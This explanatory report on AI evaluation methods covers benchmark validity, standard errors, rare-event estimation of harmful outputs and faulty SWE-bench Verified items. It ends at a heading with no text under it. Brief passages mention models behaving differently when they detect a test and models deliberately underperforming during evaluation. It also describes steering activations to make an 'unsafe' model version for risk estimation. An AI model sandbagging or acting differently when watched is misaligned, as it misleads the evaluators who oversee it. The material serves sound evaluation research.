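# Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of AI Systems, Alone and in Groups

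## What an AI evaluation measures

In an AI evaluation, evaluators run an AI system on chosen tasks and draw a conclusion about the system from the results. Developers use evaluations to compare versions of a model and decide whether to release one, and businesses use them to choose between products. European law has required them for the most advanced general-purpose models since August 2025. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks (its items) and a rule for scoring the answers.

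LMEntry, a collection of elementary language tasks, illustrates the parts of an evaluation. In one task, the model gets two words and has to say which comes first in alphabetical order. One item pairs "beach" with "silver". Each attempt at an item is a run. A short program searches the model's answer for one of the two words and marks it right or wrong, and the score is the share of right answers. Suppose a model gets 450 of 500 items right, a score of 90 percent, and its developer announces that the model can put words in alphabetical order. The announcement is a claim, and it covers much more than the test did. Nobody gave the model a list of thirty surnames, words with accents, or the same question worded differently. People who argue about an evaluation usually disagree about how well the score supports the claim.

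### Reliability and validity

An evaluation is reliable to the extent that repeating it would give the same result. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer "beach" on one run and "silver" on the next. Setting the randomness to zero does not remove all the variation, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government AI institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. One remaining cause is the way a provider's computers batch requests together. *AI Measurement Science*, a 2026 textbook by Truong and Koyejo, defines reliability statistically as the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between the systems. The rest of the variation comes from the items, the interaction between systems and items, and noise.

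Validity is how far the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. An evaluation can be highly reliable without being valid. Truong and Koyejo give the example of an AI judge, a model that grades another model's output, that is biased towards answers in a certain position. The judge makes the same mistake every time, so its grades are consistent but wrong.

When repeating a test, it also matters what is varied. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, gave the alphabet task and seven others to seven small open models, first in the original wording and then in twenty rewordings of each question. On some tasks, the score in the original wording differed from the average over the rewordings by as much as 15 percentage points, too high for some models and too low for others. On a task about causal judgments, the smaller of two Gemma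 models beat the larger in the original wording but lost to it over the rewordings. A team could therefore repeat the original test a hundred times and get nearly the same score each time, but that score could still be specific to one wording. The scores of two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, changed less, with the largest difference, about 8 points, on a film-recommendation task. All nine models are now old, so the size of the effect may be different for current ones.

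Internal validity is accuracy within the test setting, free of flaws in the method. The alphabet score lacks internal validity if the marking program rejects "Beach" because of the capital letter, or if the right word always comes first in the question. Faulty items and contamination (benchmark items in the model's training data) also reduce internal validity. External validity is how far the result holds in other conditions, such as sorting a library's whole catalogue. One threat to it is specific to capable models, which may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. Ordinary requests lack such cues.

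### Constructs, and how well benchmarks capture them

A construct is the quality an evaluator wants to measure, such as mathematical reasoning or safety, which nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is how far a test measures its construct and not something else. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, to illustrate how a construct, a task and a metric are linked. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but are less comfortable with using its scores to make claims about logical reasoning in general.

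Their main work was a systematic review. From 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, they selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and 29 experts coded each paper for its definitions, tasks, metrics and claims. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they measured, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4 percent offered evidence of construct validity. About 12 percent took all their items from readily available datasets, which can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. The reviewers give the example of items from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those items is a poor guide to how well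 it works with large numbers.

These figures describe what authors reported. A benchmark may be good even if its authors never defended it. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. The coding involved judgment, and when two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

Another way to check construct validity is to compare how benchmarks rank models. Two benchmarks that measure the same construct should rank models more similarly than two that measure different constructs. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the 48 that gave usable rankings. "Reasoning" benchmarks often agreed with "knowledge" benchmarks as closely as benchmarks within either group agreed with one another. But safety benchmarks that shared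 a label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often ranked models quite differently.

The bias test BBQ ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias tests, at least on accuracy, the score developers usually report. A sample item shows why. The model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that picks John may hold a stereotype or may just reason badly.

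The result for reasoning and knowledge is a less serious problem than it looks. As Desai and colleagues acknowledge, a single general ability may drive scores on many benchmarks at once. Reasoning and knowledge could also be different abilities that improve together as models improve, which would produce the same correlations. The BBQ result is harder to dismiss because the items themselves show how an unbiased model could fail.

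### A score presupposes a theory of capability

Jo and Wilson make a more basic point, that a benchmark score is an inference rather than a direct measurement, and the inference depends on some account of what it means to be capable at the task. The 90 percent on the alphabet test could come from a model that knows the order of every pair but slips on one item in ten. It could also come from a model that knows the order of four pairs in five and guesses the rest, since a guess between two words is right half the time (80 percent plus half of 20 percent). The score can't distinguish between these models, so reading it as "knows 90 percent of the material" already assumes a particular account of capability.

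Most evaluations, Jo and Wilson argue, silently adopt classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century. It treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The error averages out to zero and has no correlation with the true score. Under this account capability is simply average performance, and every item counts the same. Item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, makes a different assumption. There each test taker has a hidden ability θ, and in the simplest case the probability of a right answer to item *i* is

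Pr(correct) = σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the item's difficulty, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong from weak test takers, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Two models with equal accuracy can now differ in ability, depending on which items they missed. A third family, cognitive diagnostic models, replaces the single ability with a list of skills that each item requires, and gives every item a probability of a slip and a probability of a lucky guess.

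All these theories grew up around human test takers, whose mistakes one can plausibly treat as random. Jo and Wilson think that this fails for AI systems, because a change of wording, settings or context shifts a model's performance systematically. They add a term for each:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

Here s(xᵢ) is the shift due to the phrasing of item *i*, r(h) the shift due to settings such as randomness, and g(c) the shift due to context such as standing instructions. Adding items will not necessarily average out the phrasing shifts. The same people usually write all of a benchmark's items, each in one wording, so the shifts may be in the same direction.

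In Jo and Wilson's experiment, the classical and item-response accounts mostly ranked the models in the same order, but they differed in how the scores should be interpreted. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on one, because that task had easier items. An engineer who only wants to know whether a new version beats the previous one can reasonably ignore the choice of theory, and Jo and Wilson grant that benchmarks have a legitimate use as quick heuristics. Their criticism applies when the same score is used to support a scientific claim or a judgment about safety, and it seems right in those cases.

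### Why failure does not prove inability

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Having the capability is competence, and showing it on a given occasion is performance. A test records only performance. A model that fails the "beach" item may not know the alphabet, but it may also have misread the instruction, refused to answer, reached its length limit, or given the right answer in a form that the marking program did not recognize.

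Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that tests of behaviour can give only a lower bound on a model's potential for harmful behaviour. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but if the model doesn't do it, either it lacks the ability or the evaluators failed to bring it out, and the result alone doesn't show which. Bean and colleagues mention a case in which researchers ran the same tasks repeatedly and found that the best scores came from answers the model was unlikely to give. The model could do the tasks, but a single run would probably have shown a failure.

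A score is a lower bound on what a model can do only if the successes it counts are genuine. A lucky guess, a memorised answer or a solution file in the test environment can raise the score above the model's ability. A published average may therefore be too high or too low.

Evaluators usually respond to the problem of failure with elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's best performance through better instructions, tools or more time to reason. However, evaluators who adjust their instructions until the score on a set of items peaks have partly fitted the instructions to those items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises them to tune on one part of the items and report results only on a part they have not looked at. Better elicitation raises the lower bound on a model's capability but never establishes an upper bound,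 which is what someone worried about a dangerous capability would most like to have. Reuel and colleagues discussed examining a model's internal workings as a way around this limit, but judged such methods largely untested in practice.

### Agents, groups and cost

So far the model has answered one question at a time. A language model agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The software around the model, called the harness (or scaffold in many sources), supplies the tools and runs the loop. The model chooses an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. An agent sorting the library's catalogue would open files, write a script, run it and check the output. Its success would depend on the harness as well as the model, and an early mistake could spoil everything after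 it.

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether they cooperate, compete or do both. Two agents might sort half the catalogue each and then merge their work, or one might buy books from another. Each agent's result depends partly on the others, so the same seller may do well against a careless buyer and badly against a shrewd one. Reuel and colleagues point to further difficulties, such as agents having different information and trouble establishing trust. They also warn that a group may have capabilities or goals that no member has alone, and that it can be hard to tell which agent caused an outcome.

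Testing costs money at every step. The alphabet test, with 500 items and 20 runs of each, takes 10,000 answers per model, though each is only a few words long. An agent may read and write far more text on a single item, and providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. When a program can't mark the answers, evaluators need human graders, either to mark them or to check an AI judge. Agents that run code also need an isolated computer environment, which somebody has to build and maintain. The study by Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing on Nvidia's H200 chips, even though they took at most 1,000 items from each benchmark and left out tasks that needed several turns of conversation or human scoring.

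Evaluators cannot test an AI system on every possible input. Reuel and colleagues calculate that GPT-2, an older model, could receive about 10⁹⁴ different inputs of just 20 tokens, while the observable universe holds about 10⁸⁰ particles. Evaluators therefore always test a sample of inputs, and efficiency depends on choosing that sample well.

### Three open problems and a legal duty

Reuel and colleagues list reliable evaluation, efficient evaluation and the evaluation of agents, singly and in groups, as three separate technical problems that matter for governing AI. Their reliability entry also covers internal validity and whether a test is thorough enough to find a system's weaknesses. Their efficiency entry is mostly about red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a system misbehave. Separating the problems helps organise research, but in practice they conflict. Testing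 with more runs and more wordings makes a score more stable but takes more computation, and with several agents the number of possible line-ups multiplies that computation again.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, as Reuel and colleagues summarise it, already obliges providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools, including adversarial testing. The duty covers only the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives its starting date as 2 August 2025. According to AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a repost of the Commission's announcement, enforcement was planned at the time to begin a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

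Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), turns much of measurement theory into obligations. Evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which means that others can get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions. Elicitation must at least match what a relevant malicious user could achieve, and must reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. Evaluation teams must have enough computing power to repeat their runs and enough time to do their work, for example at least 20 business days for most risks. The chapter suggests "large enough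 sample sizes" as one form of evidence for internal validity, but its definition does not specify how large.

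## Twenty-two models on one question set: how uncertain a score is

The number of questions an evaluation needs depends on what the score should describe. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues studied this problem for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. They tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and compared several ways of analysing the answers. GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite tests knowledge in a range of languages.

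### Two meanings of accuracy

A developer who reports 80 percent on GPQA-Diamond may mean that the model gets 80 percent of the benchmark's 198 questions right, which Keller and colleagues call benchmark accuracy. The developer may instead mean that the model would get about 80 percent of similar science questions right, including ones nobody has written yet. Keller and colleagues call this generalized accuracy. The best estimate is often the same for both, but the uncertainty differs.

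For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so the uncertainty comes only from the model answering the same question differently on different runs. For generalized accuracy, the 198 questions are a sample. Another 198 from the same writers would have been a little easier or harder for this model, so the margin of error also has to allow for that difference.

This is why two models can differ on one measure but not on the other. Suppose that, after many runs, model A averages 82 percent on GPQA-Diamond and model B averages 80 percent. A is better on these questions, and more runs won't change that. But its lead amounts to only about four questions, and a different selection of questions might have reversed it. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

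Most people who read a score want generalized accuracy, because they will ask the model questions of their own. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, mentions exceptions where the particular questions matter, such as driving tests whose questions are all public and famous open problems. The "wider population" behind generalized accuracy is also partly a fiction, because nobody drew the GPQA questions at random from a list of all possible ones. The margin of error doesn't cover questions from another field or wording habits that all the question writers shared.

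### Deriving the standard error

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true value it estimates. To derive it, let pᵢ be the probability that the model answers question *i* correctly on a single run. The between-question variance, B, is the variance of pᵢ across questions. The within-question variance, W, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, adds nothing to W, and a question it gets right half the time adds the most.

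If evaluators run each question K times and average the results, the chance errors partly cancel and W shrinks to W/K. B stays as it was, because a hard question is still hard on the tenth run. Averaging over n independently chosen questions then divides the whole sum by n. For the wider population, the squared standard error is therefore

SE² = (B + W/K) / n

For the fixed set, the difficulty of the questions can't change, so B drops out:

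SE² = W / (nK)

Take a model with an accuracy of 0.80 on 198 questions, with B = 0.12 and W = 0.04. (When answers are simply right or wrong, B and W always add up to accuracy times one minus accuracy, here 0.16.) The formulas give these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Runs per question | Wider population | These 198 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.84 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 2.46 | 0 |

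A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score. If the evaluation were repeated many times, 95 percent of the intervals should contain the true value. With one run per question, the interval for the wider population of questions goes from 74.4 to 85.6 percent. Ten runs per question narrow it only to between 75.1 and 84.9 percent. The evaluators could have had the same precision by adding 58 new questions and running each question once, which takes 256 answers instead of 1,980. Ten runs help much more when measuring the score on the fixed set, where they cut the standard error from 1.4 points to 0.45.

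Errors of this size are realistic. The research group Epoch AI used standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points to compare pairs of GPQA-Diamond scores for models such as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A common shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST, the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. In the example, with one run, the shortcut gives a standard error of 2.84 points for both, which is twice the correct value for the fixed question set.

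### What repeated runs are worth

AI researchers were slow to adopt this kind of analysis and mostly printed the highest number in bold with no margin of error. In November 2024, Evan Miller of Anthropic set out the basic formulas in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller (2024) also worked out how much repeated runs help if a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. In that case W is twice B. Compared with one run, two runs remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds.

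Real benchmarks can be much less favourable to repetition. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models solve 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, five times each under two different prompts. LeetCode's own judging program marked all 15,840 answers. The largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance is

1 + W/B

The median ceiling was 1.34, excluding two models that had run under different settings. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14 percent, and the most variable model's by 23 percent. The GPQA example above has almost the same ceiling (1 + 0.04/0.12 = 1.33), while Miller's evenly spread questions have a ceiling of 3 because their difficulty is distributed differently. On average, a model in the LeetCode study got about 80 percent of the problems either right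 on all five runs or wrong on all five, so repetition had little variation to average out.

Zhou and colleagues used a low randomness setting (a "temperature" of 0.3), and they note that a higher temperature, or more problems of middling difficulty, would raise the ceiling. Their figures apply to short programs written in one go. An agent that takes hundreds of steps has more chances to vary between runs.

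Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove run-to-run variation. Suppose the questions are true-or-false and the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so probabilities above one half become 1 and those below become 0. W disappears, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions cannot reduce B. The evaluator would also be testing the model at a setting that its users may never choose.

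Another mistake in analyzing repeated runs is to count every run as a separate question. *AIME25* is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and as of autumn 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran it ten times, according to *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026). That produces 300 answers to the same 30 problems. If the model gave identical answers each time, the last 270 would add no information. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling the runs in their own data produced intervals about half as wide as they should have been for the wider population, and about twice as wide as they should have been for the fixed set.

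Repetition is still useful, partly because a good new problem can cost far more than another answer to an old one. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs as √(W × cost of a problem / (B × cost of an answer)). On their benchmark, repetition becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer. Evaluators also need at least two runs to estimate B and W. For a single model's score, a sensible default seems to be to run a trial sample of questions two or three times, then spend the rest of the budget on more questions.

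### Comparing two models on the same questions

Evaluators often care less about one model's score than about whether it beats another's. If each model had answered its own set of questions, the variance of the difference would be the sum of the two models' variances. But when both answer the same questions, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels in the difference. A paired comparison subtracts the scores question by question to take advantage of this:

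Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

In this formula, A and B are the two models' scores, and their covariance, Cov, is larger the more the same questions are hard for both models.

Suppose two closely related models both have the variances of the GPQA example, and their chances of success on the 198 questions have a 0.9 correlation. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference is 4.0 points after one run and 3.5 after ten. With pairing, it is 2.3 points after one run and 1.3 after ten. Repetition helps more with pairing because pairing removes most of the between-question variance, which leaves run-to-run variation as the larger part, and repeating the runs reduces that variation.

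Wang's measurements suggest that this is usually the case. He compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that run-to-run noise in the paired difference typically exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model that scores around 50 percent must lead another by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers the threshold to 8 points, and adding repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Zhou and colleagues report a low ceiling on how much repetition helps, but they measured this for a single model's score, so the two findings are compatible. Their paired comparisons still left 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard unresolved, including the whole top three.

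Wang also gives a rule of thumb for readers who have only a published table. With one run per question, the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For a model that scores 80 percent on 198 questions, that standard error is 2.8 points, so a lead of less than about 5.6 points is not significant.

Evaluators can do this calculation before they spend any money. Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test will detect 80 percent of the time:

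δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + W_A/K + W_B/K) / n)

Here ω² is the between-question variance of the paired difference, and W_A and W_B are the two models' within-question variances. For 198 questions and evenly spread difficulty, he calculates that going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. He makes an arithmetic error by using 1/9 for ω², when his assumed correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12. The correct figures are about 12.9 and 6.8 points. The same error affects his advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, which he bases on needing 969 to detect a three-point difference. His assumptions require about 727.

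### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage of text, or by translating one question into many languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten about separate passages. On the reading test DROP, which has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error three times as large.

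*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect directly on GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates by changing details such as the numbers. A small mathematics model answered many different selections of 100 problems. When each problem came from its own template, the standard deviation of the model's scores across selections was 2.7 points. When the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates, it rose to 9.2 points. The usual 95 percent intervals, calculated as if the problems were independent, contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

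The textbook correction multiplies the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In Qiu's data ρ was about 0.74 for templates. For programming tasks from the same software project it was only about 0.04, so the source of the questions matters much more on some benchmarks than on others. With only a few groups, the test data can't supply a good estimate of ρ. Qiu therefore took it from earlier results on other questions or other models, and the widened intervals then contained the true score between 93 and 98 percent of the time. This worked for average accuracy but not for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage fell as low as 76 percent.

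### Why small sets need a different interval

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors works because the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve (the central limit theorem). On a small question set, the approximation can be poor. A model that gets 20 out of 20 questions right has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval contains only 100 percent, even though the model might miss other questions. Near the ends of the scale, the interval can also include impossible scores above 100 percent or below zero.

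In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, 95 percent intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The standard correction for grouped questions also failed on small sets. For right-or-wrong answers, they recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. Both take a few lines of code. For 20 right answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from about 84 to 100 percent, which is much more believable than the CLT interval, which has zero width.

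The problem is growing because harder questions need expert writers and checkers, which makes them expensive, and new benchmarks often have only tens of questions. At 198 questions and 80 percent accuracy, the ordinary interval is still a fair approximation.

### Ability minus difficulty

Everything up to this point works with averages. Keller and colleagues also propose fitting a statistical model to every individual answer. They use a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other sciences that AI evaluators seldom use. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, starts from a simple version of this kind of model, in which the probability P of a right answer depends on the ability θ of the AI system minus the difficulty β of the question:

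log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − β

This is the item response formula from the previous section, assuming every question separates strong and weak systems equally sharply. A system whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. The chance is about 80 percent if its ability is 1.4 units above the difficulty, and about 20 percent if it is 1.4 units below.

"Mixed" refers to how the method treats the questions. It assumes that their difficulties come from a wider population with a bell-shaped distribution, and it estimates that distribution's spread. An evaluator can then calculate a system's expected accuracy over the whole distribution, which is its generalized accuracy. Every system's answers help estimate each question's difficulty.

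The extra precision depends on the assumptions. Besides the bell curve, the simple version assumes that answers are independent given ability and difficulty, and that the order of difficulty is the same for every system. A system that has memorised one hard question violates the last assumption. The Stanford chapter adds a term for each pairing of system and question to allow for such cases, but one run per question isn't enough to separate that term from luck.

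On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave accuracy estimates similar to the plain averages but with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. NIST says that the mixed model must suit the data and that evaluators can check some of its assumptions. An evaluator who reports the narrower interval should also report the one from the plain average. If the two accuracy estimates disagree, the mixed model's assumptions are the likely cause.

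The difficulty estimates showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 systems. The question writers' labels, from "undergraduate" to "expert", were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty, and the typical question was about equally hard under each label. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels were inaccurate even for people. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six datasets and also found that human measures of difficulty differed substantially from its estimates. A benchmark designer who wants a range of difficulty probably can't rely on human labels to get one.

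A group of systems averaged about 83 percent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but the sources of variation differed. In "Penguins in a Table", which asks word problems about small tables, the systems were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. In "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid, the questions were more alike in difficulty, but the systems were less consistent on each one. New questions would therefore do more to improve the precision of the penguin score, while repeated runs would help more with the fallacies score.

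Under this model, a test becomes worse at telling strong systems apart as their scores near 100 percent, even though the error on the percentage score shrinks. The information that a question gives about ability is P(1 − P), and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. For 198 equally difficult questions, the standard error is 0.18 units when a system gets 80 percent right and 0.71 units when it gets 99 percent right. This is one reason to choose questions near a system's own level.

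### Failures too rare to appear in the test

In safety testing the hoped-for result is often no failures at all, and then the usual standard error is zero and useless. A better approach is to ask which failure rates a clean result can rule out. If each independent trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5 percent:

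(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is about 3/n. A clean run through 198 questions is compatible with a failure rate of 1.5 percent. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean trials. Failure rates this low matter for a popular product. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 2,500 times daily.

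Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of trials with importance sampling, an established technique for rare events. They first make an unsafe version of the model. To do this, they compare the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add the average difference to the activations while the model writes. This version produces harmful answers far more often. They then correct for the exaggeration by weighting each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model, p, to its probability under the unsafe version, q:

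estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The sum runs over k sampled answers, and h is 1 if an AI judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the unsafe version can produce everything the original can, but it varies widely if the two models are too different. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' word probabilities and can switch back to the original model partway through an answer.

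Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on 313 harmful requests and five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely next word. But when they sampled 10,000 answers per request at normal randomness, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling generally matched the rates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

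The evidence is weaker at the lowest rates, because the brute-force figures are uncertain there. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 answers contains one harmful answer on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. Angell and colleagues left requests with no harmful answers out of the comparison. The agreement is therefore most convincing for rates of about 1 in 1,000 and above. The AI judge is another weak point. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, then at a true rate of 1 in 10,000 it produces about ten false flags for every harmful answer. Because the method needs access to the model's weights, outside evaluators can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's interface.

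Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request. When Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite the requests in 25 ordinary ways, the estimated rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated rate for the model Phi-4 rose from just under one in a million in the original wording to 19 percent in the worst rewording. Angell and colleagues used the rates from 30 percent of the reworded requests to predict the worst rates among the rest, with good results. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) had already tried this kind of extrapolation by fitting a line to the ten riskiest queries in a test, but such a forecast depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test.

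Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model, so they don't have to build an unsafe one. They pause at intervals to copy unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards harm and to drop some of the ordinary ones. They give each unfinished answer a weight and adjust the weights so that poor guesses about where answers are heading make the method less efficient but leave the estimate right on average. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested methods for even rarer events, from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. They used very small models, and the event was that a particular word became the model's top choice. Their method often did best when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, as a safety auditor might, an older method that tends to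 overestimate could beat it.

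## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: when the test items are wrong

A margin of error allows for chance and for the choice of questions, but not for mistakes in the questions or the marking. If a test rejects correct answers, running it more times makes the score more precise but doesn't correct it. In 2026 OpenAI published audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two of the most widely used tests of AI programming, and found many faulty items in both.

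### From a software issue to a test item

Carlos Jimenez and colleagues built *SWE-bench* (2023) from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. When users of an open-source project find a bug or want a new feature, they post a description called an issue. A programmer can then propose a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works. They also required at least one test to fail before the change and pass after it, which left 2,294 items.

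The AI agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. After the agent edits the code, the grading program runs two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the edit. It is there to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The item counts as solved only if every test passes.

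Items made this way take little work to make, because open-source programmers have already written the problem, a solution and the tests. But they wrote the tests to check their own solution, so a different correct solution may fail them.

### Eighty-two faulty items

OpenAI tried to remove such items in 2024. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench items and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested, which became SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress on it had slowed, and the best reported score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

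The auditors chose the 138 items that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item independently, and another team checked any fault they reported. The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 items (59.4 percent). In 49 of the faulty items, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description never mentions. The other seven had various faults.

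The item pylint-4551 shows how a test can be too strict. Pylint checks Python code and comes with a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of other programs. Python programmers can add a "type hint" to say, for example, that a variable should hold text. Pyreverse ignored these hints, and the issue is a request to show them in the diagrams. The programmer who fixed it wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, and the hidden tests start by importing a function with that name. If an agent makes pyreverse display every hint correctly but calls its function `read_hint`, the import fails, no test in that file runs, and the agent fails the item.

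The other common fault is that tests check for behavior the item's description doesn't mention. In the item sympy-18199, the original pull request fixed three issues in a mathematics library, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 faulty items make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved all of the other 418 items and no faulty ones would score 83.6 percent, less than three points above the best score at the time, 80.9 percent. A model could score higher than 83.6 percent, because OpenAI describes the faulty items as extremely difficult or impossible, and an agent might guess a function name correctly. The share of faulty items is well above the 5 to 10 percent that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had estimated.

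### Signs that models had seen the answers

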